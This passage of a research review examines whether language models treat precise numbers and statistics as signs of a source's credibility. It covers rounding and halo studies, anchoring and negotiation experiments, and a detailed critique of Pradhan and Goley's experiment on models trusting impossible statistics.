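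The correlations with human judgments were 0.41 for GPT-4o mini, 0.53 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini. The models took speakers too literally. For example, when someone claimed to have paid $10,000 for a kettle, people usually inferred an exaggeration, but the models did so less consistently.

The researchers measured the halo as the probability of the exact price stated minus the probability of other prices within $3 of it. People leaned slightly towards exact interpretations of precise numbers. The models showed a large effect in the opposite direction, with more exact interpretations of round numbers than of precise ones.

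A reversed halo can result from sound reasoning. If a listener believes that kettles cost $50 four times as often as they cost $48, the calculation in the table gives "$50" a 90% chance of being exact and "$48" only 56%. Tsvilodub and colleagues doubt that beliefs about prices explain their result, because the models' estimates of price probabilities had a correlation of about 0.9 with people's. Putting those estimates into the RSA formulas also produced output that correlated with human judgments at above 0.9. They conclude that the models had the right background knowledge and failed to apply it. However, the prices ranged from about $50 to $10,000, and the correlation across that range could be high even if a model badly misjudged how common $50 is compared with $51.

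The researchers also tried showing the models a worked example first. In it, Anne says her new toaster "cost $1000", and the reasoning goes from what she might want to communicate and what toasters normally cost to the conclusion that she is exaggerating. Shorter versions covered only her goals or only typical prices. For the last row of the table, the researchers computed the RSA formulas themselves, using the models' estimates of prices, feelings and what speakers would say.

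| Method | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Example about the speaker's goals | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Example about goals and typical prices | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Example about typical prices | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| RSA formulas with the model's estimates | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Reasoning about the speaker, the part of RSA that matters most for judging sources, helped least on its own. The reminder that toasters rarely cost $1,000 helped more. The comparison is imperfect because the full example printed in the paper ends by asking whether Anne thinks the toaster is expensive, while the shorter ones ask whether it cost $50, which is closer to the task.

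These gains do not show that the models began to treat round numbers as approximate, because the correlations cover exaggeration as well as rounding, and the worked example is about exaggeration. A model could raise its score by learning that someone who says a kettle cost $10,000 is probably exaggerating, while still taking "$50" to mean exactly $50.

### Newer models

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the same task in a collection of 258 psychology experiments run on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. On the number task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.39, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62. The average answers of 30 new participants matched those of the original participants with an R² of 0.79, or a correlation of about 0.89, so the model remained well short of human agreement. It did better than its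 2024 predecessor, which scored 0.37, although the two studies asked and scored the questions somewhat differently.

Newer models can read a precise number too literally. In one item, Fred says that his new laptop cost $51. The 66 people who answered gave only about 19% of their probability to exactly $51 and spread the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000, presumably because laptops cost more than $51. Gemini 3.1 Pro put 100% on $51 in every run, and GPT-5.2 put about 80% on it on average. GPT-5.2 explained that Fred had "explicitly stated the price was $51, indicating a precise and literal value". Claude Opus 4.7 put 90 to 95% on $51 in half its runs and rated every price equally in the other half.

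That explanation follows the halo rule for precise numbers, but applies it to a price that people found hard to believe. Wu and colleagues chose the item to illustrate severe disagreement, so it may not be typical. They also don't report how the same models treated "$50" compared with "$51", so it is unclear whether newer models still show the reversed halo.

*Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) tested what models conclude about the speaker, which is closer to trust. In one scenario, Jamie's bicycle has been stolen, and Jamie tells an insurance agent either "The bicycle cost $500" or "The bicycle cost about $500". In another version, Jamie says this to a friend who is casually thinking of buying a bicycle. Solt and colleagues (2025) had earlier shown six such scenarios to 371 people, who rated the speakers' traits from 1 to 7. They rated speakers who left out "about"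 as more competent, knowledgeable, well prepared and helpful, but also more pedantic. For every one of these traits except pedantry, leaving out "about" made a bigger difference when the situation called for an exact figure.

GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the direction of all ten effects that Solt and colleagues had found in people, but matched their sizes less closely. Mühlenbernd divided each model's effect by the human one and averaged how far the results were from 1. The average was 0.39 for GPT-4o mini, 0.54 for Claude and 1.48 for Gemini. Claude and Gemini exaggerated how much more competent and knowledgeable a speaker seemed when giving exact numbers.

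This is good evidence that models can connect exact wording with knowledge, at least when asked to rate a speaker. But the price is a round $500 in both versions, and only the word "about" changes. A model could notice that hedge even if it takes every unhedged number literally, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would rate Jamie higher for saying "$498" than "$500".

### Reasoning about the speaker, or an association?

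The conversational explanation for trusting precise numbers assumes that a model treats round ones as approximate. A model that doesn't may still favour precise sources, because its training text includes audited accounts and laboratory reports, where exact figures usually come from people who measured something. A model could learn from enough of this text that exact figures go with reliable sources, without any inference about what else a speaker might have said.

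Mühlenbernd's results can support either explanation. The models gave exact speakers a bigger advantage with the insurance agent than with the friend, so they weren't responding to the wording alone. But text about insurance claims may link exactness with competence more strongly than casual chat does.

Mühlenbernd also asked the models to list possible reasons for the speaker's wording before giving a rating. The average deviation from human effects fell from 0.54 to 0.31 for Claude and from 1.48 to 0.85 for Gemini, but barely changed for GPT-4o mini. The first ratings may have come from an association, which reasoning about the speaker then moderated. But the prompt also told the models not to assume a single level of knowledge and to give a "balanced" evaluation, which could have pushed ratings towards the middle without any reasoning about the speaker.

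The two explanations differ most clearly when a figure is more precise than its source's knowledge justifies. If a model that reasons about speakers learns that the source was guessing, it should ignore the extra digits, as Zhang and Schwarz (2013) argue people do when they doubt a speaker's expertise. A model that relies on an association between precision and reliability might still trust the precise figure more. The two models would be hard to tell apart when precise figures mostly come from informed people.

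Such a test would need care, because a model may reason about speakers in one task and not in another. Asking separately for the probability of each possible price is an unusual way to find out how someone interprets a remark, and a model that does poorly on it might still notice when a colleague gives a vague answer.

### Anchoring in language models

A precise figure could also influence a model through anchoring, even if the model doesn't treat its source as reliable. Researchers often measure this with an anchoring index, which divides the change in the average estimate by the difference between a high and a low anchor. If anchors of 500 and 1,500 lead to average estimates of 700 and 1,200, the index is 500 / 1,000, or 0.5. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect.

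*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) compared small models such as Llama 3.2 1B with larger ones such as GPT-4o and with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. It reports that the anchoring effect in people generally ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and that most models are at or above that level. Larger models were less affected by anchoring than small ones, and reasoning models were affected least.

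Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, adapted an experiment in which people see a roulette wheel land on 10 or 65 before estimating the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that each of six small open models gave to every whole percentage from 0 to 100, rather than collecting the models' answers, then compared the averages after low and high anchors. This method can detect a shift too small to change a model's most likely answer. Most shifts were towards the anchor, but their size varied a lot between models.

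Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied anchoring in bargaining in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*. They had pairs of models negotiate over 161 items from a dataset of online classified listings, twice per item in each condition. In the first condition, neither side received special instructions. In the second, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price, and in the third they also warned the buyer about this tactic. The table gives the buyer's average score, which is 1 if the buyer pays its target price, 0 if it pays a maximum price that the researchers set for scoring, and negative if it pays more than that.

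| Model playing both sides | No instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |

High opening offers raised the final price by about 26 to 44% of the gap between the two sides' targets. In one negotiation over a flat, the seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. They settled at $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and at $2,450 when the seller opened at $2,750. Warnings reduced the effect in all four models but did not eliminate it in any of them.

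Takenami and colleagues also tested reasoning models as buyers. QwQ, which is based on Qwen2.5, lost 0.26 points when the seller opened high, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5, and lost nothing on average when warned. OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o without a warning but lost less with one. Some of the effect may not be anchoring, because a seller told to start high may also bargain harder afterwards.

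Later negotiation studies found a similar effect. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), settlements between frontier models closely tracked the first number proposed. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that the final price followed the first proposal much more closely than it followed how much each side cared about price, even though the models often knew what the other side valued.

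Some current models seem to resist irrelevant numbers well when the question has a factual answer. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models 50 factual questions with anchors about 1.5 times too high or too low, and used an index to measure how far their estimates moved relative to the anchors. When the prompt said the anchor came from a random number generator, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95.

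Knowledge probably explains part of this difference. Jhang notes that a model that has learned the answer can reasonably ignore both anchors. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that confidently wrong models can resist an anchor, while unconfident models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. A model estimating a private company's customer retention has no learned answer to be confident about, so we should expect the figures it is given to influence its estimate somewhat.

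*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) created 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment by combining nine models with different personas, questions, anchor distances, ways of presenting the anchor and rules for handling outliers. Researchers could reach different conclusions depending on which version they ran.

### The missing comparison of round and precise anchors

No published study seems to have tested language models with round and precise anchors of nearly equal size, as experimenters have done with people. The existing studies vary the anchor's size but keep its precision roughly constant. Valencia-Clavijo's anchors, such as 10 and 65 or 15 and 70, are all multiples of five. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) had sellers open at round prices of $550 or $520 for a camera. Jhang rounded the high and low anchors for each question to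 the same precision.

These experiments show that a larger number leads to a larger estimate. They can't show whether a model's estimate would stay closer to the number in its prompt if that number were $4,983 instead of $5,000, because testing this requires changing the precision while keeping the size almost constant. An experimenter could repeat the design used with people by giving a model $5,000, $4,983 or $5,017 and measuring how far its estimate is from that number.

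Even if a model's estimate stayed closer to the anchor when the anchor was precise, that wouldn't prove that the model trusted the source more. As with people, precise anchors might simply lead to smaller adjustments. Round numbers are also especially common in text, and models may split different numbers into different pieces before processing them, which complicates the comparison. An experimenter would want to test many precise numbers to make sure the result wasn't a quirk of one.

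Jhang's design offers a way to separate trust from anchoring. Jhang gave models the same numbers twice, once as random output and once as figures from a "reliable reference source". The models didn't respond uniformly to this difference. A follow-up could also vary the precision of the numbers. If extra digits mattered only when the number was attributed to the reference source, that would suggest the model treats them as a sign of knowledge. If they mattered just as much for random output, anchoring would be the better explanation. Pradhan and Goley's question about which source to rely on also avoids anchoring, but it doesn't test extra digits in the headline figure.

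## Do language models give more weight to a source that reports precise statistics?

Pradhan and Goley's experiment, published in June 2026, is the most direct test of this question. Models followed a source much more closely when it described its method and reported statistics, and almost as closely when those statistics were impossible. The experiment did not add digits to the headline figure in any condition.

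### Four sources who disagree

Each trial is a workplace chat that ends with someone asking an AI assistant for its best estimate. In the venture capital setting, an investment team wants to know the customer retention rate of Aurex, a fictional software company. A partner has a hunch ("My read is retention is weak - probably around 45%"). A colleague passes on 48% from a bank's research and 45% from an executive at one of Aurex's customers. The in-house analyst, the focal source, puts the rate at 75%.

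The other two settings have the same structure. In marketing, a team wants to know how much revenue a campaign earned per dollar of advertising. The analyst reports $4.20, while the marketing chief, an advertising platform and an agency give figures from $1.60 to $2.50. In public health, a county epidemiologist estimates that 2.0% of residents are infected, while the county's health officer, a hospital network and school nurses estimate 8 to 9%.

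Each source also has an alternative figure on the opposite side. For example, in some venture capital chats the analyst gives 49% and the other three sources give 80 to 85%. Pradhan and Goley ran every combination of these figures, so the number of other sources on the analyst's side ranges from zero to three.

The analyst's message comes in six versions. These are the venture capital ones.

| Version | How the analyst describes the method | Statistics |
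|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | "I ran it through my churn model" | None |
| Valid method | "18 months of Salesforce data, 2,400 accounts, Bonferroni-corrected across customer segments" | None |
| Valid method and statistics | As above | 95% interval of 72 to 78% |
| Valid method, impossible statistics | As above | 95% interval of 74.97 to 75.03%, p = 0.0000001 |
| Misapplied method | "normalized against the cohort baseline with a heteroskedasticity adjustment" | None |
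| Misapplied method with statistics | As above | R² = 0.89 |

A Bonferroni correction accounts for the striking results that an analyst who runs many tests will get by luck. Heteroskedasticity means errors are larger in some parts of the data than in others. The misapplied versions use real statistical terms for a procedure that doesn't suit the question.

The analyst gives the same headline figure in all six versions, but writes "around 75%" in the bare claim and drops "around" in the others. Mühlenbernd's models rated speakers who left out "about" as more competent, so the missing hedge may account for a little of the difference between the bare claim and the rest.

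Pradhan and Goley also varied whether the bank, the customer and the analyst had a disclosed conflict of interest, and whether the partner mentioned an important meeting. This makes 2,304 different chats per setting. They collected 20 answers to each chat, with new names for the people and companies each time, or about 138,000 answers per model.

The main results cover six models. Four are commercial: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The other two, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3.1 32B Think, are free to download. All six could reason at length before answering.

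The caption for the sample chats in the paper's appendix describes an analyst with no allies, but in the venture capital sample the partner sides with the analyst by saying 85%. This is probably an editing slip, because the paper's count of chats with no allies is correct only if the partner disagrees too.

### How impossible are the impossible statistics?

The venture capital interval is the clearest case. It should run from about 73.3 to 76.7%, and rearranging the half-width formula shows how many accounts the reported interval would need:

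n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / half-width)² = 0.75 × 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.0003)² ≈ 8 million

That is more than 3,000 times as many as the analyst had. A simpler check also shows that the interval is too narrow. If one more of the 2,400 customers had left, the retention rate would have fallen from 75% to 74.96%, which is outside the interval. Readers can't interpret the p-value in the same message because the analyst doesn't say what hypothesis it tests.

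In the marketing setting, the analyst describes a trial that ran advertising in some of 14 market areas and withheld it from the others. The valid version reports p = 0.006, and the impossible version reports p = 0.00003. Pradhan and Goley say a permutation test could not produce the second figure. If the advertising had no effect, each area would have had the same sales in either group, so the test recalculates the difference between the groups for every possible way of dividing the areas. The p-value is the share of divisions that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

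*Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) gives the p-value as (b + 1) / (m + 1), where m is the number of other possible results and b is how many of them exceed the real one. With 3,432 possible even splits, m is 3,431, so the smallest possible p-value, when b is zero, is about 0.00029.

The analyst doesn't say whether the areas were split evenly, but any fixed uneven split would allow fewer divisions and so raise the minimum. If a coin toss had decided each area's group, there would be 16,384 possible outcomes and a minimum of about 0.00006, which is still above 0.00003.

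However, the analyst doesn't mention a permutation test either, and other tests have no such minimum. The analyst's 95% interval for revenue per advertising dollar is $3.10 to $5.30. Suppose this came from an ordinary t-test comparing two groups of seven areas. The same test would give p ≈ 0.00004 for the hypothesis that each advertising dollar brought in only one dollar of revenue. This is far closer to the "impossible" 0.00003 than to the "valid" 0.006. A model that accepts 0.00003 might be failing to check it, or reasonably assuming that the analyst used a different test.

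The public health figure has a similar problem. The epidemiologist combines virus levels in wastewater with clinical records, and the impossible version raises a reported correlation from 0.71 to 0.97. Noise limits how strongly two measurements can correlate. If reliability is the share of a measurement's variation that reflects the real quantity rather than noise, then

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

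If two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, for example, they would show a correlation of only about 0.75 even if the underlying quantities were perfectly correlated. Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling on the correlation between wastewater and clinical data at 0.62 to 0.75, and the highest published correlation at about 0.87.

Other researchers have published higher correlations. *Wastewater surveillance and an automated robot* reports a correlation of 0.99 between virus levels in one part of a hospital's wastewater and confirmed cases, and *Precision public health in schools enabled by wastewater surveillance* reports 0.925 at a school in upstate New York. Each is the strongest of several correlations the researchers calculated. The hospital figure also uses ten-day averages over a single month, and averaging removes noise. *Association between SARS-CoV-2 levels in urban wastewater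 and reported COVID-19 cases*, which covers a whole city over a longer period, found lower correlations of 0.77 and 0.79 in Changsha, China, in 2023 and 2024.

A correlation of 0.97 for a whole county is therefore suspicious but not impossible. The epidemiologist's figure also comes from cross-validating a model that combines several data sources, so a ceiling on the correlation between two measurements may not apply to it.

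Pradhan and Goley designed the three cases to range from easy to hard. Their results on "impossible" statistics are most convincing for the venture capital interval, which a reader can reject with arithmetic alone. That interval is also the only one of the three cases that consistently reduced the analyst's influence.

### The Source Preference Index

To compare retention rates with advertising returns and infection rates, Pradhan and Goley convert each estimate into a Source Preference Index, or SPI:

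SPI = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (focal source's figure − average of the other sources)

When the analyst says 75% and the others say 45%, 48% and 45%, the others average 46%. If the model answers 66%, its SPI is (66 − 46) / (75 − 46) = 20/29 ≈ 0.69. A model that ignored the analyst and averaged the rest would score 0, and one that copied the analyst's figure would score 1.

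The index also works when the analyst's figure is the lowest. In the public health setting, the epidemiologist says 2.0% and the others average 8.5%. A model that answers 4.0% has an SPI of (4.0 − 8.5) / (2.0 − 8.5), which is again 0.69.

SPI can be read as the analyst's weight in a weighted average. An assistant that weighted all four sources equally would answer 53.25% in the Aurex chat, for an SPI of 0.25.

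SPI resembles weight of advice, a measure researchers use to study how people respond to advisers. If someone first guesses 40, hears an adviser say 60 and settles on 50, they have moved halfway to the adviser's answer, so the weight of advice is 0.5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses this measure to compare advice from AI systems with advice from a human expert.

In the chats, the model gives only one estimate, so the average of the other sources stands in for its first guess. That average could be wrong, since without the analyst a model might trust the bank most and answer 48% rather than 46%. This makes a single SPI score hard to interpret, but it matters much less when comparing two versions of the same chat, because the other three sources are identical in both.

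### Valid and impossible statistics had nearly the same effect

The main comparison uses chats in which the analyst has no allies. Across the six models and three settings, SPI was 0.445 higher when the analyst gave a valid method and valid statistics than when the analyst made a bare claim. In the Aurex chat, the analyst's estimate is 29 percentage points away from the average of the others, so an SPI increase of 0.445 would move the model's estimate by about 13 points.

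The table shows the rise for each model and the analyst's share of influence, a second measure that includes chats where the analyst has allies. Pradhan and Goley calculated this share by measuring how much the model's average estimate changed when each source switched between its high and low figures, then dividing the analyst's effect by the total for all four sources. The shares here are averages over the three settings. A model that gave the four figures equal weight would have an average share of about 25%.

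| Model | Rise in SPI from bare claim to valid method and statistics | Share with bare claim | Share with valid method and statistics | Share with valid method and impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.327 | 31% | 62% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.532 | 38% | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.497 | 34% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.236 | 29% | 54% | 54% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.671 | 28% | 82% | 79% |
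| GPT-5.4 | 0.409 | 38% | 68% | 66% |

The large rise could be reasonable. An analyst who studied 2,400 accounts over 18 months probably knows more than a partner with a hunch, and a sensible person, like the models, would pay more attention after reading how the analyst got the figure. Because the chats have no true answer, the experiment can't show whether a model gave the analyst too much weight overall.

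If models check the statistics, they should give the analyst less weight when the statistics are impossible. The discernment gap, the difference between the analyst's weight with valid statistics and with impossible ones, was small. SPI with impossible statistics was within 0.03 of SPI with valid ones for all three Claude models and Qwen, and 0.06 lower for OLMo.

Pradhan and Goley also report that impossible statistics recovered about 74% of the influence of valid ones. This figure seems to refer only to the extra influence that statistics add to a methodology description, which would make it consistent with the gaps in the previous paragraph. For example, if a valid method alone gave an SPI of 0.60 and valid statistics raised it to 0.70, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.67. If the 74% applied to the whole 0.445 rise from the bare claim, the average shortfall would be about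 0.12, much larger than those gaps.

So impossible statistics helped the analyst less than valid ones, but were still better than none. A reader who noticed that the figures were impossible should trust that analyst less than an analyst who gave none.

Each model gave about 1,900 answers to each version of the message in chats where the analyst had no allies, so chance variation between answers is a minor concern for these averages. But the models were answering only six basic messages, one optimistic and one pessimistic in each of three settings, with a sentence about a conflict of interest added in half the chats. A different set of messages, with other methods and other errors, could give a noticeably different average.

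### Choosing a source without giving an estimate

To separate trust from anchoring, Pradhan and Goley repeated the chats without allies, but asked the models in one run which source they would rely on most and in another run which they would rely on least.

When the analyst made a bare claim, the models named the analyst as the most reliable of the four sources in 7 to 36% of answers, depending on the model. Random choice would give 25%. When the analyst gave a valid method and valid statistics, the figure rose to between 79% and nearly 100%. With impossible statistics, it was between 76 and 100%. Qwen had the lowest figure for all three versions.

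The answers about the least reliable source fit this pattern. The models named the analyst as least reliable in 7 to 57% of answers after a bare claim, but in no more than about 11% when the statistics were impossible.

This is good evidence that the effect isn't only anchoring, because anchoring alone would do little to explain why models name the analyst so much more often in the fuller versions.

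Asking a model to pick one source is less sensitive to smaller changes in trust, though. Because the partner, bank and customer barely explain their figures, a model could lose a good deal of confidence in the analyst after seeing the impossible interval and still trust the analyst most. The estimates are more informative, because a model that lost confidence could have moved its answer part of the way back towards 46%.

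### When other sources agree with the analyst

The wording of the analyst's message mattered most when no other source agreed with the analyst. For Qwen, the wording's effect on SPI fell almost to zero when two of the other three sources agreed with the analyst. The Claude models also responded less to the wording when the analyst had support.

Part of this pattern may come from the index. If the partner says 85%, the bank says 82% and the customer says 45%, the others average 70.7%, only 4.3 points from the analyst's 75%. A one-point change in the model's estimate then changes SPI by 0.23, compared with 0.03 when the analyst is alone. A model that treats the 45% as an outlier and gives a reasonable estimate of 80% gets an SPI of about 2.2.

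Weight of advice has the same problem when the adviser's number is close to the person's first guess. One of the summaries in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* therefore leaves out rounds where the two numbers were less than five units apart. Pradhan and Goley instead compare versions of the message only in chats where the analyst has the same number of allies, and they don't treat the lower SPI in the other chats as proof that models care less about presentation.

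Giving a source extra weight changes the estimate less when other sources agree with it. If three sources report figures between 75 and 85%, giving one of them extra weight makes little difference. Extra weight on a source that disagrees with the rest can change the estimate a lot, and Pradhan and Goley point out that someone who wanted to plant a false figure would benefit most in that case.

### Conflicts of interest and seniority

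Some information that should affect trust, such as a conflict of interest, had hardly any effect. In half of the chats, the colleague who passes on the bank's figure hints that the bank has a stake in the deal, with a remark such as "Same analyst who priced their B round." A similar hint about the customer is "They came in on the B", meaning that it invested in Aurex. Disclosing conflicts raised SPI by only 0.018 on average (−0.006 to 0.027 across the models). When the analyst was alone, the effect was 0.056, about an eighth of the effect of a valid method and statistics.

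Models may still take conflicts of interest into account. A model should lean towards the analyst when the bank has a conflict and away from the analyst when the analyst has one. The average appears to cover disclosures about all three sources, so these effects could partly cancel out.

Some of the disclosures also sound like reasons to trust the source. The venture capital analyst mentions using the "same model I built when I sourced them", which hints at a personal stake in the deal but could suggest experience with the company. In the public health setting, the epidemiologist with the high estimate says that the model "predicted the spring surge two weeks before state surveillance" did, and a reader would be right to trust the epidemiologist more because of this track record.

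Seniority had no measurable effect on average, and no model's SPI changed by more than 0.013. But the chats contain only a hint of the rank of the person asking for the estimate. In the senior version, the partner mentions meeting "the other partners" at an investment committee, while in the other version the partner just asks the team to agree on a figure. The partner also admits to giving a personal reading of the situation, so a model has little reason to defer to rank.

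Models do respond to clearer descriptions of a source. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), they gave more weight to answers attributed to human experts than to those attributed to other language models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) kept the source and its claim the same and changed only the stated percentage of times the source had been right before. Models followed the source more often as that percentage rose.

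### Replications and newer models

No independent replication or detailed critique of Pradhan and Goley's experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Developers have released several models since the ones it covers, so its exact percentages may be out of date. A few later studies look at related questions.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) suggests that the effect of precise statistics might depend on who reports them. It asked models to rate the credibility of a scientist and a spiritual leader who made empty spiritual-sounding statements, then gave both equally empty statements in the vocabulary of physics. On a seven-point scale, the scientist's rating rose by at most 0.89 points, while the spiritual leader's fell by between 0.40 and 4.60. Pradhan and Goley changed only the message of the analyst, whom readers would expect to use statistics. A customer's executive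 who cited Bonferroni corrections might gain less credibility, or even lose some.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on documents that argued for wrong answers to exam questions in psychology, economics and health. It used only questions that every model usually got right without the document. In a multiple-choice test with documents written like encyclopedia articles, the models usually chose the document's wrong answer. Across this test and two older ones, only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew.

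Luo and colleagues also wrote the documents in styles ranging from a social media post to a scientific article and put them into realistic tasks. They argue that a careful model should become more cautious when false evidence looks more authoritative, because readers are more likely to act on it. None of the five models did this consistently. The study shows that a convincing document can override a model's own knowledge, but the whole document changes at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of any statistics.

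In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested how two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, respond to the statistics themselves. The models judged biological hypotheses, such as whether a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a type of cancer cell. They saw up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and gave a new probability after each. In the drug experiments, each result included the effect size and a p-value.

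On average, both models raised their probabilities after supporting results, lowered them after contrary ones and changed them little after inconclusive ones. They therefore took the numerical values into account, at least when they had little other information. They also changed their probabilities by more than the eventual outcomes justified. But every result came from real published data, so Igoe and colleagues did not test whether these models would give less weight to a figure that no experiment could have produced.

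## Is precision the cue, or the look of a careful method?

Pradhan and Goley conclude from these results that models "treat numeric precision as a credibility signal regardless of coherence". This implies that models should trust a source more when its numbers are more precise, even if the numbers make no sense. The results for individual settings support neither claim well. Only the venture capital setting made any interval narrower, and there the change reduced the analyst's influence on all six models.

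### Which numbers became finer

Since the headline figure never gains a digit, any extra precision has to come from the statistics in brackets after it.

| Setting | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | Interval of 72 to 78% | Interval of 74.97 to 75.03%, p = 0.0000001 | Interval 100 times narrower, plus a new p-value |
| Marketing | Interval of $3.10 to $5.30, p = 0.006 | Same interval, p = 0.00003 | Smaller p-value |
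| Public health | Interval of 1.2 to 3.1%, r = 0.71 | Same interval, r = 0.97 | Higher correlation |

In marketing and public health, the new figures have no more significant digits than the old ones, but they describe a stronger result, with clearer evidence that the advertising worked and a better fit between the epidemiologist's model and the data. In the chats where the marketing analyst gives the lower estimate of $2.20, the p-value drops from 0.04, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold, to 0.00008. A model that takes such figures at face value should trust the analyst more. If it does, it has failed to check them, but this is weak evidence about whether it favours finely stated numbers.

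Pradhan and Goley print a reasoning excerpt for marketing that discusses an interval of 3.797 to 3.803%, but none of the marketing messages they list contains that interval. It may come from an earlier version of the materials. If some of the marketing answers were responses to messages with intervals like that, the marketing test would have included impossibly fine precision after all.

### Results in each setting

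The next table covers venture capital. All three versions include the valid methodology description, so only the statistics differ. The first three columns of figures show the analyst's share of influence on the model's estimates, and the last three show how often the model named the analyst as the most reliable source. GPT-5.4's last figure is calculated from its average over the three settings.

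| Model | Share, no statistics | Share, valid | Share, impossible | Most reliable, no statistics | Most reliable, valid | Most reliable, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 92% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 81% | 98% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 94% | 98% | 52% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 18% | 49% | 39% |
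| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 35% | 65% | 51% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 100% | 100% | about 95% |

The analyst had almost exactly the same influence on Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 with the impossible interval as with no statistics. Pradhan and Goley write that a rational agent should find impossible statistics no more credible than none, and these three models met that standard. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo did worse, because with them the analyst who gave the impossible interval kept between half and two-thirds of the extra influence that valid statistics had brought.

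Opus judged the analyst more harshly when asked to choose a source. It named the analyst as most reliable in 52% of answers, down from 94% when the analyst gave no statistics. In a separate run, it named the analyst as *least* reliable in 31% of answers, compared with 0% without statistics. GPT-5.4's results were mixed. The analyst's share of influence was 16 points lower than with valid statistics, and GPT-5.4 named the analyst as least reliable in 18% of answers, but it still chose the analyst as most reliable nearly every time.

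The other two settings look very different. This table averages the analyst's share of influence over the six models.

| Version of the message | Venture capital | Marketing | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| Misapplied method | 29% | 37% | 47% |
| Misapplied method with a fit statistic | 31% | 41% | 50% |
| Valid method | 42% | 64% | 65% |
| Valid method and statistics | 60% | 77% | 74% |
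| Valid method, impossible statistics | 47% | 79% | 79% |

In public health, every model gave the epidemiologist more influence with a correlation of 0.97 than with 0.71. In marketing, the smaller p-value raised the analyst's share slightly for five models and made no difference for OLMo. The question about the most reliable source is uninformative in marketing, because every model already chose the analyst in at least 98% of answers without any statistics.

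Averaging over the settings hides these differences. With the impossible figure, Opus gave the analyst 12 points less influence in venture capital, 3 points more in marketing and 9 points more in public health. These changes cancel out, so the analyst's average share is 75% with both valid and impossible statistics. Opus clearly reacted to the figure that arithmetic rules out, although the average suggests that it ignored whether the numbers were possible.

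Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that models partly discount the venture capital interval. Their explanation is that the problems in the other settings take specialist knowledge to spot. That is plausible, but the settings differ in other ways. The venture capital message has 28 words, and the suspicious interval takes up much of its second half. The public health message has 63 words and about ten numbers, with the correlation at the end, so a model could easily pass over it. It is also less clear that a model should object to the correlation or the marketing p-value, since neither is strictly impossible.

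### Other differences between the messages

In the venture capital version, the analyst gives a narrow interval and also adds a p-value that readers can't interpret, so we can't be sure that the interval caused the loss of influence. The p-value alone could put off a careful reader. It could equally have helped the analyst with Haiku, Qwen and OLMo, offsetting some of the damage from the interval.

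The version without statistics still contains many numbers. Pradhan and Goley removed the intervals, p-values and correlations but left in the description of the data. The venture capital analyst still mentions 18 months and 2,400 accounts, the marketing analyst 48,000 people who saw the advertising and 12,000 who didn't, and the epidemiologist 340 wastewater samples and 12,400 clinical encounters. When a methodology description raises the analyst's influence, these counts may be part of the reason. A count alone doesn't seem to be enough, though, because the misapplied versions also give a sample size and gained much less influence.

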